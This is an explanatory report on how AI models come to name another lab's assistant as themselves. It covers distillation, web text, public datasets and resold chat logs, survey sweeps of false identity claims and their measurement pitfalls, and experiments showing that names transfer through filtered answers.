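# How behavioural traits pass between AI labs through model outputs, and how they can be traced

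## How can one lab's model learn from another lab's outputs?

Large language models learn to write from existing text, and other language models now write a growing share of that text. One company's model can therefore come to resemble another's in its stock phrases, the way it declines requests, and sometimes the name it gives for itself. There is dispute about how often this happens, how it happens, and how anyone could prove it.

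A model makes a false identity claim when it names another lab's model or company as itself or its maker. The online survey *Some models don’t identify with their official name* recorded one from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Asked "Who are you?" with no other instructions, Kimi settled in its written reasoning on the answer "I am Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic." This suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi on text from Claude, a rival American model. But in the same survey, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its name as ChatGPT when asked in Chinese, and on another prompt it named the Chinese lab DeepSeek as its developer. One reader wondered whether such answers always reveal training on the other model's output, which would mean that Claude was trained on DeepSeek's. Another reader called that "extremely unlikely".

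### Where a model's name and manner come from

Developers build a chatbot in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict each next token (a word-sized piece of text) in hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer anyone. Šekrst observes in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) that it may well follow a question with another question.

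Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers continue the next-token training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user's questions well. Human raters then commonly compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. This process produces the assistant persona, the character with a name, a manner and values that the model plays for its users. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes this character as the main contribution of most post-training.

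A model can learn its maker's name from very little data. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), teach the model who it is. Those were enough for it to learn the name, and it sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models too. A few hundred stray examples that carry a rival's name might therefore compete with the name of the model's actual maker.

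Text supplied along with the user's question can also affect which name a model gives for itself. A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight, and it may contain the name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic" and concludes that the chat websites of the models it studied appear to use very similar wording. The same study queried a ChatGPT model through the API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model, and found "significant identity confusion", particularly when the model was asked which version of Claude it was, which is a leading question. With a prefill, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My name is", and the model continues from there. If the prefill already contains a name, the answer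 is weak evidence of anything, because models tend to continue in the direction the text has taken.

### Teacher and student

In distillation, developers deliberately train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "I'm", a teacher might give "happy" 60 per cent, "glad" 30 and "sorry" 10. Developers who have the teacher in-house can train the student to match all three figures. If p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's, training lowers the sum, over all tokens w, of p(w) · log(p(w)/q(w)), which reaches zero only when the two agree. Developers who have only the finished text see "I'm happy", so they train the student to lower −log q(happy) and can't tell that the teacher gave "glad" 30 per cent.

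Training on a teacher's finished text pulls the student toward the same result as training on the teacher's full probabilities, but it takes more data. This holds if the teacher samples its answers directly from those probabilities, because the average loss on the text then equals the loss on the probabilities plus a constant that does not depend on the student. Rival labs nearly always work from finished text because providers rarely expose the full probabilities, and because two labs' models usually split text into different tokens, which makes the probabilities hard to match up.

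Distillation is not improper in itself. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude, but calls distillation a legitimate method that leading labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation between labs can also be legitimate. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets others distil it. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek also published small models distilled from R1 alongside it, some of them built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Most commercial providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have terms that forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

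### Four routes between labs

The widest route is the open web, from which labs take much of their pretraining text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate comes from running AI-text detectors on a sample of about 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and correcting for the detectors' error rates. The share has grown by some 8 percentage points a year since early 2025, mostly on small sites that few others link to. Some chat logs also become public. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan) reports that Claude conversations users had shared by link appeared in Google's results in July 2026. An earlier lapse had exposed almost 100,000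 ChatGPT conversations. It is unclear whether any lab's crawler collected these conversations.

Learning from such text is incidental, because nobody at the student's lab chose that teacher. A web page typically contains finished prose without the prompt, the reasoning or any label for the model that wrote it. It is less clear whether such text can carry a persona. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several bodies of training text. The phrase never appears in The Pile, an older pretraining corpus of 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer corpus that includes chatbot transcripts, and about 2,664 times per billion in one set of post-training dialogues. Before post-training, OLMo 2, an open model whose pretraining text came largely from Dolma, could write lines for a chatbot in a story, but it spoke in the first person as an AI in only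 0.8 per cent of its replies to a plain question. It seems, then, that a model learns a range of characters from web text and that post-training determines which one it adopts when answering the user. However, the model had only about a billion parameters, and Dolma predates most of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured, so the result may understate what today's web can pass on.

Public datasets of model answers are usually used in post-training, where the persona forms. The practice spread quickly in early 2023. In March, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Later that month, an academic team trained Vicuna, also from LLaMA, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to the site ShareGPT. Unlike Alpaca's short single exchanges, which were generated for training, these were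 real dialogues and could include what ChatGPT had told users about itself. Much larger collections followed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses one of them, WildChat, which holds 1,039,785 conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024.

Many newer datasets concentrate on reasoning. Each row of the dataset in *NaturalThoughts* (2025) contains a question, DeepSeek-R1's intermediate reasoning, and its final answer. Guha and colleagues released 1.2 million examples with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, as the teacher. Examples like these show how the teacher works through a problem at length, but they give it little reason to refuse a request or introduce itself. For an earlier version, the team verified mathematics and code by matching answers and running tests, which catches wrong results but doesn't remove the teacher's phrasing. The documentation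 initially names the teacher. But developers also combine datasets (one OpenThoughts release included 600,000 samples from another project), and after several rounds of this, a developer may no longer know which model wrote the text.

Deliberate distillation through an API gives the student's lab the most control, because its staff write the prompts that the teacher answers. In the campaigns that Anthropic describes, they chiefly asked for coding, tool use and reasoning. The replies normally don't include probabilities, and they may not include the teacher's full reasoning. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning instead, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the earlier document, Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and used the grades as a source of reward for training. This would push a student toward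 Claude's judgements even if it never saw any of Claude's prose.

A lab can also buy conversation logs. Companies that resell access to American models, often in countries where the makers do not offer them, can record every conversation that passes through them. Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses, alleges that SenseTime's training material included transcripts that intermediaries had logged and sold. These logs contain real requests and whole conversations, on subjects the buyer did not choose, and the buyer cannot be sure which model produced them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 access points at three unofficial resellers. Each access point was advertised as providing a particular model, and 11 failed a fingerprint check for that model. The team treats a mismatch as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof, and does not extend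 the rate to other resellers. Still, a lab that pays for one model's transcripts may get another's, and the maker of the model that produced them may have no record of the buyer.

### How two models can match without copying

A shared trait is not enough to show that a model learned by any of these routes, because the same resemblance can arise in several other ways. The most familiar is that both models learned from a common third source. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to an OpenAI page. iFlytek attributed this to public datasets that many companies use and that contain such links. The third source may also be a model. For example, two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs will resemble each other even though neither learned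 from the other.

Li and colleagues then compared the outputs of 27 models and attributed the false identity claims among them to hallucination. They reason that a model whose answers follow a clearly different distribution from ChatGPT's cannot be ChatGPT under a new label. This is a good argument against rebranding but a much weaker one against distillation, since a student model that learned from some of ChatGPT's answers and a lot of other data would also have its own distribution.

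Labs also train their models toward similar goals. They hire people to rate answers, give them broadly similar guidance on helpfulness and harm, and train toward the answers those people prefer, so two models could arrive at the same apologetic refusal independently. Agreement between models is common. *Forty Questions* (2026) draws on a census that asked 105 models 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a color", and found that their answers converged strongly. A match between two models therefore means little unless we know how closely other models match.

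Models can also share traits through common ancestry. Developers often start from someone else's open model, and traits from its pretraining may appear in every model built on it. Two companies that both build on Qwen can therefore share a habit that neither took from the other. The reasoning models that Guha and colleagues compare were built from just four models, three of which are Qwen models or derive from one.

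Sometimes a model's answers are explained by a hidden system prompt that the provider added, which, as *Forty Questions* points out, can change the answers without changing the model. The survey in *Some models don’t identify with their official name* left out 25 models because every provider available for them on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, inserted hidden instructions. Testers can occasionally detect these instructions when they are billed for more input tokens than they sent.

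A model may also give another model's name because the provider silently forwarded the request to that other model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar. If one of those customers had asked "Kimi" for its name and read "Claude", the answer would have been correct but would have revealed nothing about Kimi's training. A provider can also train on the replies it forwards, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot saved part of this traffic and did so.

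A model may also identify itself as another lab's assistant by chance. If it has had little training on its own name, it is most likely to complete "I am" with the name of a famous assistant. A commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name* recalls that some models trained only on pre-2022 text, with no name in their post-training dialogues, call themselves Siri or Alexa. Asking enough models enough questions will produce some answers like these.

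### Inheritance and intent

People arguing about cases like Kimi's tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether the student model got the trait from the teacher's text, by whatever route, or would have had it anyway. The second is whether anyone at the student's lab intended to train it on that teacher's outputs.

A model's use of another model's name or phrases doesn't reliably show whether its lab distilled that model. A model may inherit a phrase from web pages that its developers never looked at. A lab may also distil a rival on a large scale but strip every mention of the rival's name from the data, and its model will then introduce itself correctly. Inheritance can also be partial, since a student model might pick up the name "Claude" but none of Claude's character. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* proposes to test for this by putting "You are Claude" in a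 model's system prompt and checking whether its behaviour moves toward Claude's or only the name changes.

Evidence that a model inherited a trait from another lab's model may not show whether its developer intended to train on that model's outputs, and vice versa. A model's outputs can help establish inheritance, but even a perfect match cannot show whether the text came from an API account or a web crawl. Account records and invoices can help establish intent. A receipt for a million Claude transcripts would show that a lab wanted them, but not whether a particular apology in its model came from Claude, from Qwen or from the raters.

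## How often do models say they are another lab's assistant?

Users reported false identity claims before anyone counted them, and Li and colleagues list several early cases. Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, said it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu. Google's chatbot Bard, also asked in Chinese, said that Baidu had developed it and that Google had not, and it maintained this when the user repeated the question in English. Chatbots' tendency to agree with leading questions can't explain why Bard denied being developed by Google. In both cases an American model claimed a Chinese identity, whereas most later accusations were that Chinese models had copied American ones.

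The best-known early case dates from December 2024, shortly after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3 model. The technology site Neowin reported that users who asked "What model are you?" sometimes got the answer "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture". On 27 December the AI researcher Lucas Beyer generated eight answers, and the model called itself ChatGPT in five and DeepSeek-V3 in three. Eight answers are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the true figure could lie anywhere between about 25 and 90 per cent), but they show that one model can give two different names for itself.

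Li and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first systematic study of identity confusion in models. They put up to 77 questions to each of 27 models, using Chinese for models from English-speaking countries and English for Chinese ones, and stopped questioning a model once it gave a confused answer. Seven of the models (26 per cent) gave one. The study's definition of confusion also covers vague self-descriptions and claims to abilities the model lacks, so this figure is not strictly a count of false identity claims. Crediting the wrong creator was the most common type, at 63 per cent of the confusion observed. Because questioning ended at the first confused answer, the study didn't measure how often each of the seven models gave such answers. The researchers also assumed that developers were acting in good faith, which made the study a poor test for undisclosed copying.

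### Two sweeps in 2026

The survey that recorded Kimi K2.5's "I am Claude" ran in March 2026 and covered 102 models, each called 56 times with no system prompt. Some calls asked for the model's name in English or Chinese, some were greetings such as "hi", and some asked "Are you...?" with the model's official name. A script searched the answers, and any visible reasoning, for the names of other models and companies. It found false claims by 38 models. (The survey's introduction gives 36, but its results count 64 models that always identified themselves correctly, which leaves 38 of the 102.) DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, 77 per cent, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39 per cent. DeepSeek V3, the model from the 2024 reports, was at 16 per cent. A separate paper from January 2026 had found such claims by 11 of 41 models.

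A larger sweep in August tested 190 models with eight short questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", each asked five times in each of eight languages, again without a system prompt. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once in their 320 answers. About 8 per cent of the roughly 60,800 answers contained a wrong name, but the median model gave one in less than 1 per cent of its answers.

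These figures are compatible because a few models produce most of the wrong names. About 76 of the 190 models never give a wrong name, and the median model gives at most three in 320 answers. The half of the models with the fewest wrong names therefore adds almost nothing to the total, so the other half must average at least 15 per cent for the overall average to reach 8 per cent.

The share of models that ever give a wrong name also depends on how many times the tester asks. A model that gives a wrong name at random in one answer out of 200 has about a 24 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 56 calls (1 − 0.995^56), and about an 80 per cent chance in 320 calls (1 − 0.995^320). The August sweep used more calls per model and six more languages, so the rise from 37 per cent of models in March to 60 per cent in August doesn't show that false claims had become more common.

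ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, an online dashboard that includes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows a similar distribution. ZenMux asked 48 models "Who are you?" in ten languages, about a hundred times in each. Another company's name appears in 8.2 per cent of the 50,700 answers, and 26 of the models named another company at least once. Three models gave more than half of these wrong names: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a preview of Tencent's Hy3, and a preview of LongCat 2.5 from the Chinese delivery company Meituan.

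| Test | Models | Answers from each model | Models with at least one false claim | False claims among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 27 | up to 77 | 7 (26%), including other kinds of confusion | no figure |
| March 2026 sweep | 102 | 56 | 38 (37%) | no figure |
| August 2026 sweep | 190 | 320 | about 60% | about 8% |
| ZenMux | 48 | 1,000 to 1,100 | 26 (54%) | 8.2% |

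The two figures of about 8 per cent match partly by luck. Chinese companies made 28 of ZenMux's 48 models. With only 48 models, one that always gives a wrong name would add two percentage points to the figure.

### One wrong name or many

Whether a model keeps giving the same wrong name is more useful for tracing its training than how often it gives a wrong one. In the August sweep, 95 to 100 per cent of the false claims by Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 named Claude, so these models seem to have learned that particular name. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers, but it claimed more than a dozen different identities, and the most common made up less than half. It seems to have learned no name and to pick one each time it is asked.

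Moonshot's Kimi models could consistently call themselves Claude because Moonshot trained them on Claude's answers, but a public dataset of Claude conversations would have the same effect, and a model may also pick up a name along with a style of writing. The Instruct versions of OLMo, Ai2's open model, called themselves ChatGPT just as consistently. This is weaker evidence of training on ChatGPT's answers, because "ChatGPT" is also the most likely guess for a model that has had little training on its own name.

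Even models from the same company can differ sharply. In ZenMux's results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash names OpenAI in 77.1 per cent of its answers, while V4 Flash does so in 2.2 per cent. V4 Pro names OpenAI in 0.5 per cent and Anthropic in 7.3 per cent. These differences seem more likely to come from each model's post-training than from a single body of copied text, which we would expect to make all three models favour the same name. However, no public information shows which data was used to train each model.

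The August sweep also included a question that suggests a name, "Are you X?", in English and Chinese. X was one of ten real assistants (leaving out the model's own family) or one of three invented ones: Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. No model can have learned from an invented assistant, so a yes to one of those names can only reflect a tendency to agree. If a model says yes to Claude 30 per cent of the time and to the invented names 25 per cent of the time, only the five-point difference is specific to Claude.

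Models accepted Qwen most readily, then Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. In the open questions, most wrong answers were ChatGPT or Claude, so the two tests don't measure the same thing. A model may accept a name that it would never give in answer to an open question, or reject one because its developers trained it to. After the DeepSeek V3 reports, every lab knew to look for the mistake "I am ChatGPT". If a model now denies being ChatGPT but accepts Claude, this may reflect which mistake its lab corrected more than which model it learned from.

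### When Claude calls itself Qwen

Anthropic's own models also misidentify themselves. Within hours of Claude Opus 4.8's release on 28 May 2026, users who asked it in Chinese what model it was sometimes got the answer "Tongyi Qianwen", the Chinese name for Qwen (Gjorgjievski, *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, 2026). A Chinese commentator posted a screenshot and claimed that Anthropic had distilled Qwen. The accusation spread within a day, partly because Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude that February.

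Models do sometimes say they are another lab's assistant, though not everyone could reproduce this. One developer who tried on 30 May got neither Qwen nor DeepSeek as an answer. In the August sweep, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when the question was in Chinese, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March sweep. ZenMux found that Opus 4.8 identified itself correctly in every English answer, in 99.1 per cent of answers in traditional Chinese, and in only 67.3 per cent in simplified Chinese. When it was wrong in simplified Chinese, it usually called itself DeepSeek, and it never called itself Qwen in any language. Unlike in the March sweep, Sonnet 4.6 was always right in Chinese, but it was right in only 83.6 per cent of French answers. The newer Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 made no mistakes in any language.

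One proposed explanation is that a reseller had sent the users' questions to Qwen, which is cheaper than Claude. This may account for some of the screenshots, but it can't account for all the wrong names. Gjorgjievski reports that a user of V2EX, a Chinese developer forum, suspected a reseller and switched to Anthropic's official API, but the model still said it was Qwen. In the August sweep, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names at about the same rate through OpenRouter and Amazon's cloud service as it did directly from Anthropic.

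Gjorgjievski argues that the unstable answers count against distillation, because a real trace of it "would likely fail the same way every time". This is not a good test, because models normally pick their words partly at random, and one that has learned two names will sometimes give one and sometimes the other, as DeepSeek V3 did in Beyer's eight answers. A better argument against distillation is that the wrong name keeps changing. Between them, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 have claimed to be, or to come from the makers of, Qwen, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Mistral. To explain all four names by distillation, we would have to suppose that Anthropic distilled four rivals. Still, Gjorgjievski acknowledges that nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it used any Qwen outputs in training.

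He prefers the explanation that Claude learned these names from ordinary Chinese web text. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes under a permissive licence, and its self-introductions and sample outputs are common on the Chinese internet. An assistant that introduces itself in Chinese text is therefore probably Qwen or DeepSeek more often than Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to give its own name, but if most of the training examples are in English, the model may fall back on what it learned from the web when it gets a short Chinese question with no system prompt.

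ZenMux's results fit this account well. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, and traditional ones in Taiwan and Hong Kong. We would expect this gap between the two scripts if the wrong names come from web text, but not if the model is just weak in Chinese. The wrong name Sonnet 4.6 gives most often is Mistral, a French company. It appears in about 18 answers, which matches the number of French answers that Sonnet got wrong. Tencent's Hy3 has wrongly named the Russian companies Yandex and Sber and the Korean company Naver. It is much more likely that questions in Russian or Korean lead the model to name a local assistant than that Tencent distilled all three.

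Moonshot and DeepSeek could offer the same defence, and it would be inconsistent to accept it from Anthropic but not from them. It fits the Kimi K2 models less well, because Kimi K2.5 called itself Claude in reply to "hi", in English, and hardly ever gave any other wrong name. But the English web also contains a lot of Claude's text, so a high and steady rate of claiming to be Claude makes training on Claude's outputs more likely without showing who supplied them.

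### What can go wrong in an identity test

The August sweep dropped 58 of its original 238 models because they had hidden system prompts. Such prompts can mask a false claim by supplying the right name, but they can also cause false claims. *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, concerns Antigravity, a Google coding tool that lets users choose among models. One reply explains that models often guess which version they are unless the instructions tell them, and adds that the writer's own copy answered the same question with "I'm Antigravity", the name of the tool. Leaving out the system prompt makes the comparison between models fairer but the test less like ordinary use. People whose app tells the model its name probably see far fewer false claims than the sweeps recorded.

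The host can matter even when it adds no instructions. In the August sweep, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names more often through Google's cloud service than through the other hosts, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Nobody has explained the gap for Opus. Sonnet 4.6 gave slightly fewer wrong names through Google's service, but that difference was within the range of chance. Unofficial resellers are much less reliable. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a test by the German research centre CISPA in which "Gemini-2.5" bought through proxies scored 37 per cent on a set of medical questions, against 83.82 per cent through Google's own API. The gap is so large that at least some of the proxies were probably serving a different model.

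Sweep results could also be distorted if a lab forwarded the test requests to another lab's model. Anthropic alleges that many of the conversations Chinese labs passed to Claude came from people using third-party routing services, and both 2026 sweeps relied on such a service. There is no evidence that forwarding affected either sweep, but checking a host for hidden instructions would not have revealed it. Where a developer has published a model's weights, testers can rule out forwarding by running the model on their own machines, as testers did for ten models in the August sweep.

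The wording of the question strongly affects how models answer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether 17 text models would admit to being an AI when asked in realistic situations. The models' rates ranged from 8 to 92 per cent, but the phrasing of the question mattered more than the choice of model, explaining 26 to 37 per cent of the variation. AISI did not ask for the models' names, but Sonnet 4.6's switch between ChatGPT and DeepSeek suggests that phrasing affects those answers too. A survey that uses only one or two phrasings can therefore make a model look much better or worse than it is.

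The language used in a test can reverse its result. Tencent's Hy3 gave its own identity in 98.2 per cent of ZenMux's answers in simplified Chinese and in 0.9 per cent of those in French. In the August sweep, the Qwen2.5 models had high rates of wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish and none in Chinese, while Opus 4.8 had this problem only in Chinese. A tester who used only Chinese would conclude that Claude had an identity problem and Qwen had none. Figures pooled across models hide these differences and depend on which models are included. Models in the August sweep gave the fewest wrong names in English, whereas ZenMux's models, most of them Chinese, identified themselves correctly most often in simplified Chinese.

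A person or, more often, a program must then read tens of thousands of answers. The March sweep searched for names with fixed text patterns, which can mistake a passing mention of ChatGPT in a model's reasoning for a claim to be ChatGPT. The August sweep used a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, as a judge to extract the name from each answer. Even a very accurate judge can distort the results. If none of the 190 models had ever given a wrong name, but the judge had misread three answers in a thousand at random, about 60 per cent of the models would still have seemed to give a wrong name at least once, which is the share the sweep reported. Its published examples show that models did give many of the wrong names it counted, so judge errors can't explain the whole figure. But when a model has only one wrong name in 320 answers, a person needs to check it. A judge that misreads three answers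 in a thousand could not produce Perceptron Mk1's 88 per cent, or hundreds of answers that all name Claude.

The categories can also be misleading. ZenMux records a confusion when Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, names "SpaceXAI" as its developer, though this appears to be a newer name for xAI. A model that fails to identify itself also hasn't necessarily claimed to be another model. The three models from inclusionAI, a Chinese developer, identified themselves correctly in only 30.4 per cent of answers, but nearly all the rest were refusals or replies that gave no name, such as "I'm an AI".

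Finally, developers fix the problem once people notice it. By the time Li and colleagues tested iFlytek's Spark, whose apparent link to OpenAI had caused the controversy, it answered every question about its identity with the same sentence naming iFlytek. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 also stopped calling itself Claude within days of a test in July 2026. A survey can therefore miss a false claim if it runs a week too late, and two surveys of what seems to be the same model may be testing different versions of it. Such fixes take little work. A few hundred examples were enough to teach Tülu 3 its name, and a lab can also add the name to a system prompt without retraining the model. Kimi K2.6 and K3.1 Pro never name another company in ZenMux's results. Moonshot may have changed what it trains on, or it may only have taught the models to say "Kimi", which would leave anything else they had learned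 from Claude in place.

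## Can a trait pass through text that never mentions it?

An experiment published in July 2026 found that a model can pick up the name "Claude" from Claude's answers even when the name appears nowhere in them. This weakens an objection from a commenter on *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, who doubted that plain copying could explain why Kimi calls itself Claude. The commenter's reason was that a lab training on another model's answers can automatically delete that model's name or replace it with its own model's name.

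### A thousand answers with the names removed

The researchers started from No Robots, a public dataset of everyday requests with answers written by people. They left out requests that came with a system prompt or involved playing a chatbot. They collected new answers to the remaining requests from six teachers: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. A text filter searched the requests and answers for model names, lab names and other information about AI. The researchers dropped every pair it flagged, about 1.2 per cent, and kept the first 1,000 pairs from each teacher.

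Next they fine-tuned open models, each on one teacher's answers. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on. With 64 examples per step, one pass through the data takes only 16 steps. They then asked each student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, with no system prompt. GPT-4.1-mini read the answers and recorded which assistant the student claimed to be.

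The clearest results came from OLMo-3-32B, a base model from Ai2. Before any fine-tuning, it called itself GPT in 25.6 per cent of its answers and Claude in 4.0 per cent. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the GPT figure to 70.5 per cent. Training on Sonnet 4's answers raised the Claude figure to 52.8 per cent, and training on Sonnet 5's raised it to 54.0 per cent. When asked "who do you work for lol", the model trained on GPT-4o's answers named OpenAI and the one trained on Sonnet 4's named Anthropic, each seven times out of eight.

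Comparing these figures with the untuned model overstates GPT-4o's influence. Training a base model on any set of questions and answers makes it act more like an assistant, and so more likely to give an assistant's name, most often ChatGPT's. To measure this effect, the researchers also trained a student on the original human-written answers. It named some AI model in 62.5 per cent of its answers, up from 50.0 per cent before training, and called itself GPT in 45.5 per cent. So human answers would also have produced about 20 points of the 45-point rise that followed training on GPT-4o's answers, and only 25 points are due to GPT-4o. The student trained on human answers called itself Claude just 2.8 per cent of the time, so the whole 50-point difference is due to Sonnet 4's answers.

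Human answers are a weaker control for models that already have a name from post-training. A follow-up from August 2026, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, found that training on human-written answers greatly weakened the existing names of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, while AI-written answers weakened them less. If GPT-OSS calls itself GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers than on human ones, the reason may be that GPT-4o's answers weakened its original name less. This can't explain why OLMo began to call itself Claude.

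Chance in the sampling cannot explain the rise in Claude claims either. Each student gave 176 answers, and the number claiming to be Claude rose from 5 to 93. Answers to the same question tend to agree, so the test may contain as few as 22 independent observations, which would give a standard error of about 11 points for a percentage near 50. The 50-point rise is far outside that range, but GPT-4o's 25-point difference is less clearly outside it. The researchers also trained each student only once, with one random seed and an untuned learning rate. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

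### How a style could supply a name

The researchers think the name comes from pretraining. A base model is trained on many pages where text in a certain style appears next to the name of the assistant that wrote it. One document in Dolma, for example, is a conversation in which a speaker labelled "Claude" lists reasons to take an interest in Claude. If later training makes the model write in Claude's style, "Claude" becomes the most likely name for the speaker.

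This is a case of persona selection, an explanation that *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* takes from work by Marks and colleagues. Under this explanation, a model learns characters in pretraining, and context or later training selects one of them. The text that selects a character doesn't have to name it. The commenter who doubted the copying explanation also cited an experiment in which training a model on Hitler's favourite foods and musicians led it to identify as Hitler.

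If this is right, a name should transfer only when the student has already been trained on a lot of text that connects it with a style. The researchers counted names in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus and found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, about 950 times the 65,831 mentions of DeepSeek. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3's answers had little effect on the name OLMo gave. Counts for "Claude" and "Gemini" are harder to interpret, because some of the hits come from text about other subjects, such as paintings or galaxies. Other models also seem able to identify few assistants from their writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to name the model that had written a text, and 97.7 per cent of their guesses were GPT or Claude models.

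Newer base models should also show a stronger effect, since more of their pretraining text comes from assistants. The researchers tested nine base models and found this pattern. GPT-4o's answers made every model except Pythia call itself GPT significantly more often. Pythia was trained on The Pile, the older corpus in which Šekrst found no instance of "as an AI language model". Claude's answers had a clear effect only on later models, and Gemini's only on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. This trend is weaker evidence than the counts, because newer models also differ in size and training methods. Size seemed to matter, since the larger OLMo and Qwen models took on their teachers' names more readily than the smaller ones.

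The best evidence is that students usually named the wrong version of their teacher. After training on Sonnet 4's filtered answers, Qwen3.5-397B introduced itself as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", an older model. Those answers could not have taught it that name, so Qwen must have known it already. Of the 115 answers in which this student claimed to be Claude, only 12 named a Claude 4 model, and all the other students together produced one more. Most named an older model from the teacher's family, which people have had more time to write about online.

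The researchers also tested whether the effect came from the answers' style. For the three post-trained students that Sonnet 4's answers had affected most, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the answers in cartoon-caveman speech, without formatting. "Rio de Janeiro" under a bold heading for Brazil became "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro." Two of the three students lost nearly all of the effect when trained on the rewritten answers. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 points of its original 66-point rise in claims to be Claude, so it may also have been responding to the answers' content.

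However, the rewriting changed the writer as well as the style, because GPT-4.1-mini produced the final text. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* tried to separate these two factors. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same kind of requests while imitating one another, either on instruction or from three unlabelled examples. Three students were then trained on the results, in 36 combinations. If style alone determined what a student calls itself, a student trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude should call itself Claude.

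On average, imitation raised the students' claims to be the imitated model by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The students called themselves by the name of the model that had actually written the answers 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did. However, their style did move towards the imitated model. A classifier that could identify the writer of ordinary answers 82 per cent of the time scored the students' writing about 11 points closer to that model.

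This result is weaker evidence against the persona-selection explanation than it first appears, because the imitations were only partial. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the classifier still found the student's writing most like that of the real writer. The name a student gives itself may depend on habits that the imitators failed to change. But better imitation should then have made students at least a little more likely to use the imitated model's name, and it did not. When Gemini imitated GPT, the students' writing moved about 30 points toward GPT's over three training runs, while their claims to be GPT fell slightly. So the student seems to respond to something in the writer's text other than the features the classifier detects, and nobody has identified it. DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception, sometimes shifting substantially toward calling itself Claude when it learned from Gemini's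 imitations of Claude.

### Where the name did not transfer

Not every model's answers have this effect. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 produced little change in OLMo-3-32B. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 no longer writes like the ChatGPT that dominates the web, so OLMo doesn't recognise its style. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning Sonnet 5 should have had less effect than Sonnet 4, and on OLMo it did not.

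Results varied even more among the ten post-trained students. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, GPT-OSS only called itself GPT more often, and a model named Inkling changed only when trained on Gemini's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B changed most. Qwen claimed to be Claude 4.0 per cent of the time after training on human answers and 40.3 per cent after training on Sonnet 4's, although it still answered politically sensitive questions about China in its own way.

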